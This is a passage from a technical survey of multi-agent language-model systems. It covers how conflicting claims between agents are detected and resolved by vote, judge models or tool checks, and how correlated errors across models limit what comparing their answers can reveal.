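A detector can report a conflict between claims that are both true. One agent may give the length of a route as 62 miles and another as 100 kilometers. One may give a company's revenue for the calendar year and another for a financial year that ends in June. Two figures for a city's population may differ because only one includes the suburbs. In rules and contracts, two clauses that seem to conflict may be compatible because of an exception. *CLASH* (2026), which presents a method for finding contradictions across policy documents, cites earlier research showing that judging whether clauses conflict depends on context, exceptions and the scope of a clause.

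*ExComm* describes a mistake of this sort on a GAIA question. The consistency module suggested a correction to a valid calculation because it had confused the units. The agents still had their own calculation alongside the suggestion, recognized the mistake, and answered correctly.

When real conflicts are rare, a detector's false alarms can easily outnumber the conflicts it finds. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports tests on documents, some with one planted contradiction. In one setting, GPT-4o detected 79% of the documents with a contradiction and wrongly flagged 30% of those without one. At these rates, if about half the documents contain a contradiction, 72% of the flags are correct. If only 10 documents in 100 contain one, the detector finds about 8 of them and also flags 27 of the other 90, so fewer than a quarter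 of its flags are correct. Newer models may well do better, but the share of correct flags falls as contradictions become rarer for any detector that raises false alarms. Most claims that capable agents make on the same point are probably compatible, so most of the conflicts flagged by a program that compares them could also be false.

A second check can remove some false positives. *LegalWiz* (2025) runs an entailment model on pairs of passages from legal documents, then has a language model judge the result. The combination reduced false positives and reached 92% accuracy, better than either method alone.

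Missing units can hide a real conflict as well as cause false alarms. If one agent writes "100" meaning miles and another writes "100" meaning kilometers, the records appear to agree. Recording the unit, date and definition with each claim prevents both errors.

Other misses depend on the model and its instructions. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), researchers searched privacy policies for contradictions using several combinations of model and instructions. Together, they found 18 real contradictions, but 15 of these were found by only one combination each, and none by all of them. So little overlap suggests that the policies contained others that every combination missed.

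Pooling the flags of several detectors finds more conflicts, but it also collects every detector's false alarms. *ExComm* repeats its comparisons, which gives the module more chances to detect a conflict it missed, as long as both claims remain in the documents.

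## How a conflict is settled, and how often that corrects the error

When one agent has recorded 96 and another 72, a system can count how many agents recorded each value, have a judge model compare the reasoning behind them, or work out the value again with a tool or a source. The choice of method matters most when only a minority of the agents is right, or when every recorded claim is false.

### Majority vote

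A vote requires only the claims, and the most common one wins. A correct minority therefore always loses, and if every claim is false, a false claim wins. With one agent on each side, the outcome depends on the tie-breaking rule.

Even so, siding with the majority is usually the better choice. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions from six tests. After two rounds, the models were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of these (25.5%). That share ranged from 14.0% on a test of pronoun reference to 47.0% on a test of common sense.

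Voting on an intermediate claim is riskier than voting on final answers, because an agent that recorded nothing on the point has no vote. If two of four agents recorded 72, one recorded 96 and the last recorded nothing, 72 wins with the support of only half the agents.

The decision rule also matters. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven decision rules for discussions among three copies of a small Llama model. Voting did better than consensus rules on reasoning tasks, and consensus did slightly better on knowledge tasks. But on one of the three reasoning tests, voting's advantage was only 0.2 points. One rule, which let each agent vote for as many answers as it liked, produced no decision in 59% of cases because the agents often approved of every answer.

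### A judge model

A judge model reads the competing answers and the reasoning behind them, then picks one. A correct answer given by only a minority of agents can still win if the judge recognizes it. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, tested this on 81,390 stored sets of eight answers to 16,278 questions. A vote chose the right answer in 63.8% of the sets, and taking the judge's favorite raised this to 69.0%. A vote that gave more weight to answers the judge ranked higher did best, at about 70.9%. All three methods chose from the same answers, so the gains came entirely from how they chose.

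The judge helped when correct answers were outnumbered, but on questions that the answering model usually got right, taking the judge's favorite was 3.2 points worse than voting. The judge was least reliable where correct answers were rarest, ranking them above wrong ones less than half the time, which is worse than chance.

He and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they gave GPT-4o, as judge, the full logs of the debates that had ended two to one and let it overrule the majority. It did so correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times, so the system would have done better without the judge. The researchers attribute this to blind spots that the judge shares with the debating models.

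Their count probably overstates the harm, though. By their tally, always siding with the lone model would have produced 175 correct changes and 511 wrong ones, which together make up all 686 splits. They therefore seem to count a change as wrong even if the majority was also wrong, in which case the change does no harm. GPT-4o is also old by late-2026 standards.

He and colleagues did better with a small statistical classifier trained on features of each debate, such as whether the lone model kept its position and introduced new arguments. The classifier overruled the majority correctly 39 times and wrongly 9 times, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points. But they adjusted how readily it intervened separately for each test, using the same questions they scored it on. With one setting for all six tests, the gain fell to 1.1 points.

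A judge may do better with a narrower question. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) arrange the agents' reasoning as a tree. Steps the agents share form the trunk, and a branch begins wherever the agents diverge. The judge, called an auditor, sees the steps leading up to a split and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses a branch.

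On school arithmetic problems where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, an ordinary judge that read the complete solutions chose the right answer in 6.7% of cases. A model that solved the problem again was right in 34.7%, and the auditor in 65.4%. When the majority was right, the auditor kept the majority's answer 97.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues also developed training that teaches an auditor not to favor popular answers, so the tree may not fully explain these results. On harder contest problems, the judge scored 72.7% and the auditor 81.8%. These percentages match 8 and 9 cases out of 11, so the difference may be a single case.

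Hiding the vote counts is a simpler way to stop a judge from siding with the majority. The method in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) withholds them and tells the verifier that all the solutions may be wrong. For each solution, the verifier must also go back to the problem and quote the facts that the solution depends on, rather than quoting the solution's restatement of them. This should expose a misreading of the problem, no matter how many agents share it.

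Correct answers still get lost at this stage. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) sorted 100 failed debates by hand and found 17 in which the correct answer had come up but was not selected. In Ji and colleagues' experiments with medical questions, five agents read one another's answers before a judge decided. When the most common initial answer was wrong and another agent had the right one, the system still reported that wrong answer 73% of the time.

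### Checking with tools or sources

A short program can list every two-digit multiple of 24 and show that the largest is 96. The result doesn't depend on how many agents recorded 96, so a majority can't outvote a correct minority. The program would also find 96 if the agents had recorded only 72 and 48.

Direct checks can be much more reliable than judges. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares two ways of grading 120 tasks that agents had carried out in ordinary computer programs. The grades from a language model that used screenshots and the agent's log matched those of human graders on 95 tasks, while the grades from a checking program that read the software's actual state matched on 113. But developers had prepared these checking programs in advance. A system that settles conflicts on new problems has to devise its own checks, which can be weak. In the earlier finding, only about half of the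 solutions that passed an agent's own check were correct.

Running code also doesn't help much if the final decision is still a vote. The method in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) runs competing programs on the same test inputs and favors those whose outputs match those of the most other programs. Running the programs shows exactly what each one outputs, but if most of them share a bug, the correct program loses the vote.

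*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) compared ways of choosing among eight programs that one Qwen model wrote for each problem in a coding test. Picking at random gave a correct solution 66.2% of the time, and the trained version of the execution vote raised this to 73.6%. A perfect selector would have reached about 81.1%. With 64 programs per problem, a perfect selector would have reached 86.3%, because more problems had at least one correct program, but the vote reached only 73.7%.

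A separate check can also work on single claims, as in *Beyond Answer Voting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a small model solve each problem three times and compared the intermediate claims. In one problem, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return, and another 60 leave, and the task is to find how many are still outside. The three solutions gave 90, 15 and 75, and the tie-break chose 90, which ignores the 15 that returned. A larger model then worked out the disputed number from the problem before comparing it with the conflicting claims. It rejected the claim behind 90, and the small model rewrote its solution and got the correct answer, 75.

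Over 4,868 questions, this procedure corrected 63 wrong votes and made 29 correct ones wrong. With another small model, it corrected 38 and made 7 wrong. The verifier had more capacity than the model it was checking but no tools, so a check with code or sources might do better. With the first model, the verifier chose one claim over another 1,241 times, but this led to only 173 attempts to rewrite a solution, because the procedure triggers a rewrite only if the winning answer depended on the rejected claim and the evidence supports a different answer.

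### When every claim is false

In Liu and colleagues' results, the procedure corrected a wrong vote much more often when at least one of the three solutions was correct. With the first model, it fixed 60 of the 442 wrong votes where a solution was correct, and only 3 of the 864 where all three were wrong.

If all the claims are false, someone has to solve the problem again, and may do better without looking at the claims. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) gave a small Qwen model sets of four solutions to contest mathematics problems and had it write a new answer. In a second condition, the same model saw only the problem.

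| Correct solutions among the four | Vote | New answer after reading all four | New answer from the problem alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15.5% | 27.7% |
| One | 15.6% | 67.2% | 43.0% |
| Two or more | 96.0% | 88.7% | 59.7% |

When all four solutions were wrong, reading them cut the model's accuracy nearly in half. The wrong answers themselves may not be the main cause, because solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy. After reading four solutions, the model also wrote only about 1,700 tokens (word fragments) on average, compared with 8,300 when it saw only the problem. With one correct solution, reading seemed to help, but the difference between the last two columns was not statistically significant. The advantage of voting over reading in the bottom row was not significant either.

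In real use, nobody knows which row applies, so a process that settles conflicts should be allowed to reject every claim and should preferably calculate the value before it is given the agents' records. Training may also help. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes how to train a model to recognize a correct answer held by a minority and to build a new solution when none of the candidates is right.

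### The ExComm procedure

*ExComm* settles conflicts with tools while the agents are still working, so that a correction can arrive before an agent has built much on its mistake. After each step, the system does the following:

1. The consistency module reads all the belief documents and writes a conflict report.
2. A separate process investigates each conflict, alternating between reasoning and tools. In the running example, it uses Python to confirm that both 96 and 72 are divisible by 6 and 8, and chooses 96 because it is larger.
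3. The module sends the result, with a short justification, only to the agents in that conflict.
4. Each of these agents adds the result to its belief document as an outside suggestion that may be wrong, and keeps its old claim.
5. A second component, the diversification module, compares the agents' plans and changes some of them if they have become too alike.

The Python check in this example works only because one of the agents was right. If the agents had recorded 72 and 48, both wrong, the check would have confirmed that both are divisible and chosen 72 as the larger. The process may also calculate the answer from scratch, since its task is to find the correct value and not just the better claim. But *ExComm* doesn't report how often the process succeeds when all the claims are false.

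Sending results only to the agents involved in a conflict lets the others continue with their own approaches. In one contest problem, an agent mistook an astroid, a four-pointed star shape, for a circle. The module detected that other agents disagreed, confirmed the astroid's equation, and sent the correction. The agent adopted it and kept the rest of its work.

Adding corrections instead of overwriting the old claims protects against mistakes by the module. If the module wrongly replaced 96 with 72, both agents would hold 72, and the next comparison would miss the error. On the GAIA question mentioned earlier, where the module had confused the units, the agents could reject its correction because they still had their own calculation. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and they don't report how often the module was wrong or how often agents accepted a bad correction.

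The diversification module acts on agents' plans rather than on facts. For example, if two agents both plan to count down from 100 and test each number for divisibility by 6 and 8, the module may instruct one of them to list the multiples of 6 below 100 and keep those that are divisible by 8. Each agent receives at most one such instruction per step and must follow it. In a geometry problem, all the agents had planned to use coordinates until the module instructed one of them to use classical geometry, and only that agent solved the problem. A lone correct answer can still lose because *ExComm* chooses the final answer by majority vote.

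### What the procedure gained

The researchers tested *ExComm* with four agents on the AIME exams and the three levels of GAIA, and averaged the results of three runs. They compared it with a vote among four separate agents, the same setup with regular self-revision added, and tree search, which explores several partial solutions and drops the less promising ones. The recovery rate in the table is the share of errors that an agent corrected before giving its final answer, as judged by the same kind of critic models that counted the conflicts.

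| Method | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite: accuracy | Recovery | Qwen3.5-4B: accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents and a vote | 39.8% | 18.5% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| The same with self-revision | 39.4% | 19.9% | 57.3% | 57.7% |
| Tree search | 40.5% | 12.9% | 52.4% | 51.4% |
| *ExComm* | 46.2% | 38.7% | 62.3% | 61.8% |

*ExComm* was about five points more accurate than the best alternative with both Gemini and Qwen. The recovery rate nearly doubled with Gemini but rose only four points with Qwen, whose agents already corrected most of their errors when they revised their own work. A higher recovery rate doesn't always mean higher accuracy, since with Gemini, tree search had the lowest recovery rate but was the most accurate of the alternatives.

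The gain varied across tests. With Gemini, *ExComm* scored 30.8% on GAIA Level 2 and tree search scored 30.0%. With a much larger Qwen model, *ExComm* averaged 63.0% and the best alternative averaged 59.5%, but *ExComm* was slightly behind on GAIA Level 3.

The researchers also adapted two older methods in which agents share much more. In multi-agent debate, agents read one another's progress and revise their own work. This method averaged 41.0% with Gemini. In mixture-of-agents, a model merges the agents' work after each step, and they all continue from the merged version. This method averaged 42.6% and beat *ExComm* on GAIA Level 2 with 34.0%. It also made the agents' reasoning nearly identical, with a diversity score of 4.2 out of 100, compared with 60.5 for *ExComm*.

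Four agents with *ExComm* did about as well as eight separate agents on AIME (66.5% against 66.0%) and slightly better on GAIA (32.6% against 30.6%). They also cost less to run on AIME 2024. But they were slower, taking a median of 10.5 minutes per problem against 7.9, because the agents have to wait while the module investigates conflicts.

### Which part of the procedure helped

The researchers added the components one at a time with Gemini and measured accuracy and recovery after each addition.

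| Version | AIME 2024: accuracy | Recovery | GAIA Level 3: accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | 65.3% | 32.6% | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| Conflicts resolved, old claims overwritten | 68.3% | 33.5% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Conflicts resolved, corrections appended | 71.4% | 33.6% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Plans diversified as well | 72.5% | 50.6% | 14.8% | 25.6% |

On AIME, resolving conflicts and appending the corrections added 6.1 of the 7.2 points gained in accuracy, but only 1.0 of the 18.0 points gained in recovery. Diversifying the plans added the other 17.0 points of recovery and hardly any accuracy.

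This is odd if the procedure works by getting agents to correct their errors. Chance may be part of the explanation. The exam has 30 problems, so three runs produce 90 final answers. A gain of 6.1 points is five or six answers, and the 1.1 points from diversification are one.

The vote may explain some of the rest. If three of four agents already have the right answer, correcting the fourth raises the recovery rate but doesn't change the result. When the vote is close, correcting one agent can change the result. A few corrections in close votes could therefore raise accuracy by several points, even if many other corrections had no effect on it.

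On GAIA Level 3, conflict resolution made little difference. Accuracy fell from 9.0% to 8.0% when corrections overwrote the old claims, and rose to 9.3% when they were appended instead. *ExComm* suggests that overwriting made the agents too alike for open-ended problems. That is plausible, but a one-point drop is very little evidence, since on a 100-question test it would be three answers over three runs. Diversification accounted for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy (5.5 of 5.8 points) and about three quarters of the improvement in recovery (12.3 of 15.9 points).

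These results only partly support the idea that visible conflicts cause the gains. Resolving conflicts probably helped on AIME, but most of the extra correction on both tests appeared only when the system also changed the agents' plans.

This could have happened in two ways. Agents with different plans calculate different things, so they may contradict one another's errors more often and give the consistency module more conflicts to resolve. Or an agent that starts on a new method may recalculate a value and drop its old mistake without any conflict. In the first case, comparing claims still corrects the errors, and diversification makes it more effective. In the second, comparison contributes little to the correction. Testing diversification without the consistency module would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers didn't do so. They also don't report whether the number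 of conflicts rose when the plans became more varied.

### Why the two rates cannot be subtracted

About 70% of errors met a conflicting claim, and agents using *ExComm* corrected 38.7% of theirs. These percentages describe different errors, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that about 30% of errors were visible but went uncorrected. The researchers counted conflicts in runs by separate agents, but they measured recovery in runs where *ExComm* was already changing what the agents believed and planned, so those agents made different mistakes. For instance, if an early correction prevents three later errors, those three are never counted.

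Agents also correct errors that no other agent contradicts. Separate agents, which receive no information from one another, recovered from 18.5% of their errors with Gemini and 47.8% with Qwen. Some of the 38.7% may therefore be unmentioned or shared errors that an agent noticed by itself. If so, even more conflicting errors went uncorrected than the subtraction indicates.

The scoring also differs. An error counts as conflicting only if another agent had contradicted it by the step at which it occurred, but it counts as recovered if the agent corrects it at any time before the end. The conflict count excludes findings that the second critic rejected as mistaken, while the recovery measurement has no second check. When an agent's final answer is wrong, the critic must list at least one unrecovered error, so the recovery rate partly reflects how often agents answer correctly.

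The most useful number would be the share of conflicting errors that the procedure corrects. To find it, the researchers would have to sort the errors from *ExComm*'s runs into conflicting, shared and unmentioned ones, then count the corrections in each group. Comparing the groups would also show whether a conflict makes an error more likely to be corrected.

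## Why agents make the same mistake

Comparing agents reveals an error only if at least one of them avoids it, so the method works better when agents make different mistakes. Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program without consulting one another, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given versions will fail together on only one input in a million.

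### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of this assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. To enter the experiment, each had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the screening would not remove the same fault from every program. The researchers then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a carefully tested reference program.

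Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

In some pairs, one program failed on almost every input that the other failed on. A program by a student in Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one by a student thousands of miles away in Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in a million, so if the failures had been independent, the two programs would have failed together on less than one input on average.

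Some of these failures came from the same mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another because the rest of the code differed, but whenever it made the second program fail, the first failed too. In other cases, students made different mistakes in unrelated parts of their programs that happened to cause failures on the same inputs.

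Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and three former students disputed the result for years. They argued that the project was too small and its testing inadequate, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates had been published. The critics' main counterexample counted faults but didn't test whether failures were independent. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test this, on 20 other programs written with a method close to the one the critics preferred, and also rejected independence.

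Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that neither experiments nor arguments justify assuming independence in software that must be extremely reliable.

One of the critics' objections matters most for agents. Mark Joseph pointed out that a vote gives a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson had counted every joint failure. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no usable output has failed too. That is a good answer for a missile defense system, which has to keep working, but a less good one if the aim is to detect errors, because two different wrong outputs reveal an error. The Airbus A310 used two programs in this way to control its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over.

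### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. The agents used 23 models to write 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 passed the screening. Two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million. If their failures were independent, this would happen about 115 times in a million.

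Changing the programming language did little to prevent joint failures. Shape of Code counted the inputs on which two or more programs in the same language failed, and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. All of these must be among the 429 inputs, so at least 416 inputs caused joint failures in all three languages.

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of redundancy but don't eliminate it. A single program failed 387 times in a million on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times.

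The two teams disagree about the cause. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, whose specification Ron and colleagues used, had thought that ambiguity caused none of the joint failures they found.

### How correlation hides errors

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. Suppose two models judge a list of claims that are all false, and they wrongly accept shares p1 and p2 of them. False agreement (FA) is the share that both accept:

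FA = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1))·√(p2(1 − p2)).

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. The second adds the effect of the error correlation, ρ, which is 0 if knowing where one model errs gives no information about where the other does. False agreement can't exceed the smaller of p1 and p2, because two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is. Coverage is the share of the better model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing:

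coverage = 1 − FA / min(p1, p2).

Take models with error rates of 10% and 5%.

| Error correlation ρ | Both accept the same false claim | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum for these error rates) | 5.0% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 cuts coverage from 90% to about half. If both models have the same error rate p, coverage is (1 − p)(1 − ρ), which is close to 1 − ρ when the models are accurate. Making both models more accurate leaves fewer errors to find, but unless ρ also falls, the share of those errors that goes unnoticed never drops below ρ.

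Gorbett and colleagues measured coverage for 15 open-weight models on five sets of claims. Their main figures come from probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether it treats a claim as true. Coverage averaged 39% with one kind of probe and 43% with another, so with either kind, more than half of the mistakes produced no disagreement on average.

With the models' own yes/no answers, median coverage was only 16% on one set of claims and 3% or less on two others. This is largely because many models are biased towards "yes" and so accept the same false claims. When the researchers moved the threshold for a "yes" to remove this bias, false agreement fell from 30.2% to 13.3% of false claims.

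The 34% estimate for a single other agent in *ExComm*'s experiment measures something different from the probes' coverage, though the two figures look similar. An agent in that experiment could miss another's error by never mentioning the point, while a probe has to judge every claim.

### How alike the errors of language models are

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), uses stored answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, where random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, against 13% by chance.

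More accurate models made more similar errors. In a regression for Helm, two average models from different companies share a wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds about 2 percentage points on Helm and almost 7 on the other leaderboard. Two of the best models from rival companies may therefore have more similar errors than two mediocre models from the same company.

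Faulty answer keys may explain part of this rise. If the key to a question is wrong, accurate models will agree on the correct answer, and the analysis will count their agreement as a shared error. As models improve, such questions could make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

A correlation can also look worse than it is because of how researchers define an error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. But good forecasters must share many of these errors, because if an event with a 20% chance happens, everyone who correctly forecast 20% is off by 80 points in the same direction. The human figures come from a different study, so we can't use them to tell how much of the 0.77 has this harmless cause.

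### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts error correlation into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of statements, deciding whether the first entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer. With k judges and an average error correlation of ρ between pairs, the formula is

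effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. That number stays below 1/0.391, or about 2.6, no matter how many similar judges are added. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. That is much better than the panel's usual 72%, so unanimity was evidence that a verdict was correct. But nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right in 99.99% of such cases. Treating the judges as independent would therefore lead someone to expect one error in 10,000 unanimous verdicts, when the actual rate was about one in 11.

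The panel looks more useful if its job is to expose errors. The judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and were right on 290 of those and wrong on 29. The majority was wrong on about 280 pairs, and the judges disagreed on about 250 of these, roughly nine in ten. But they also disagreed on about 430 pairs where the majority was right, so a reviewer who checked every disagreement would have had to check 681 pairs.

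*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also shows that comparing answers can expose errors that a vote doesn't correct. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Nearly every time the vote was wrong, then, some model had given the correct answer, and comparing the answers would have shown a conflict.

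Copies of one model are less likely to disagree. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 students drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI models. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. The answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement cases. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but a smaller check with Claude Opus 4.7 also found high agreement on 88% of questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

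### Wrong together or wrong in the same way

Comparing two agents' claims misses an error only when both agents make the same one. If both are wrong but one records 72 and the other 48, the mismatch still reveals a mistake.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses two probabilities to separate failing on the same question from giving the same wrong answer. Joint failure, J, is the share of questions that both models get wrong, out of those that at least one gets wrong. Error agreement, E, is the share of these joint failures in which the two wrong answers match. Multiplying J by E gives the share of questions with at least one error on which both models give the same wrong answer.

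E depends strongly on the form of the question. With yes/no questions E is always 1, because there is only one way to be wrong. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put 3,000 yes/no items about the features of writing systems to four models, and all four were wrong on 172 of them, so comparing their answers could not have exposed any of those errors.

| Questions | Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | Expected by chance |
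|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 100% | 100% |
| Helm, four options | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard, mostly ten options | 42% | 13% |
| GPQA, GPT-4.1 with three Claude models | 50–71% | 27–38% |

The last row comes from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* and is based on only 12 to 15 shared failures per pair. Its chance figures account for the wrong options each model tends to choose, which makes the agreement above chance more convincing. The overlap in wrong answers was much worse on Colombian law questions, where models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

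In the earlier example, with error rates of 10% and 5% and a correlation of 0.3, coverage was 51% for yes/no verdicts. If the models instead choose between several answers, and give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, coverage rises to about 70%. If they give the same wrong answer in only 42% of those cases, coverage is about 79%.

In Kohli's three-way judgments, all nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but they gave the same wrong label on only 29. On the other 22, they were split between the two wrong labels, so comparing their answers would have flagged those pairs even though no judge was right.

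Agents should therefore record the values they find, not just their verdicts. If two agents are asked whether the largest number is 96, and one found 72 while the other found 48, both will answer no and seem to agree.

### When every model fails

With more than two models, pairwise correlation no longer determines how often they all fail. The table shows two sets of three models (A, B and C), with each model answering four questions.

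| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set: who is wrong | A, B and C | A | B | C |
| Second set: who is wrong | A and B | A and C | B and C | nobody |

In both sets, each model is wrong on two of the four questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so the error correlation is zero for every pair. But in the first set all three models are wrong on the same question, while in the second at least one model is right on every question.

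Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this in general and measures the effect on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 (5.2%) of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems with open answers. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs predicted 2.1%, and fitting it to every pair separately raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The prediction was exact for pools of two and got worse as the pool grew, which suggests that nearly all the models fail on the same small group of problems.

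The 5.2% is an upper limit for silent errors, and probably a loose one. Chen counted an item if every model got it wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. With 67 models and open answers, some probably did. An automatic grader scored the answers, and the best model got only 83.6%, which is surprisingly low for the strongest models of 2026. If the grader rejects a correct answer because of its form, it may do so for all 67 models, which would inflate the 5.2%.

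Open answers also have a drawback. Chen gave models 79 GPQA questions with the answer options and then without them. With options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models failed on 10 of the 79, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. A model choosing from four options will sometimes guess correctly, and in a large group at least one model nearly always does. Open questions remove these lucky answers, but they also let wrong answers vary more. Chen's counts don't show which effect is larger for silent errors, because they don't include how many of the 10 questions got the same wrong answer from every model.

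### Whether different models help

The obvious remedy is to use models from different families, but the evidence for it looks contradictory. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs from the same family, such as two Llama models, with pairs from different families. With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

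Chen, however, found that diversity helps. On a hard multiple-choice test, a vote among different models of similar accuracy beat a vote among repeated answers from the single best model. With three answers per vote, the advantage averaged 2.7 percentage points and appeared in all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

Both results can be true, mainly because the studies use different baselines. Gorbett and colleagues' baseline is two different models from one family. Chen's is one model answering several times, which is much closer to what developers do when they run parallel agents. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for repeated answers and 0.42 for the different models.

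| Change | Error correlation | False agreement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| From copies of one model to different models (Chen's correlations) | 0.80 to 0.42 | 16.8% to 10.7% | 16% to 46% |
| From the same family to different families (Gorbett and colleagues' correlations) | 0.36 to 0.26 | 9.8% to 8.2% | 51% to 59% |

The two rows use correlations from different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful. Replacing a copy with a different model nearly triples coverage. Choosing that model from another family adds a little more. Family also matters less in Chen's own data, where the average correlation on the hard test was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them.

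Accuracy explains the rest. In Gorbett and colleagues' comparison, only about half of false agreement came from correlation, and the remainder was the overlap expected by chance given the two models' error rates. Two of the five families contained just one model each. These two models could appear only in cross-family pairs and were less accurate than average, which cancelled much of the benefit. In the example, a partner from another family loses its whole advantage if its error rate is 26% instead of 20%. A different model that replaces a copy could have an error rate of about 42% before it became as uninformative as the copy.

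That last figure applies to exposing errors, not to voting, where two weak models can outvote a strong one if they agree. When Chen combined 15 models of unequal quality into every group of three, the vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the group's best member on the hard test. In a comparison, a weak partner can't overrule the stronger model, but it does create many more conflicts in which the stronger model was right, and somebody has to settle them.

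False agreement also varies widely among pairs of the same type. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs in Gorbett and colleagues' data, so a developer would learn more from testing a particular pair on questions with known answers than from checking which companies made the models.

### Where shared mistakes come from

Much of the agreement between copies comes from the question, which makes some wrong answers more likely than others. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* tests this by estimating from other runs how often a model gives each wrong answer to a question, then drawing simulated answers independently at those rates. Where the majority of GPT-4.1's answers was wrong, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the observed agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on the AIME mathematics exams. For five open-weight models, it reproduced practically all of the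 agreement.

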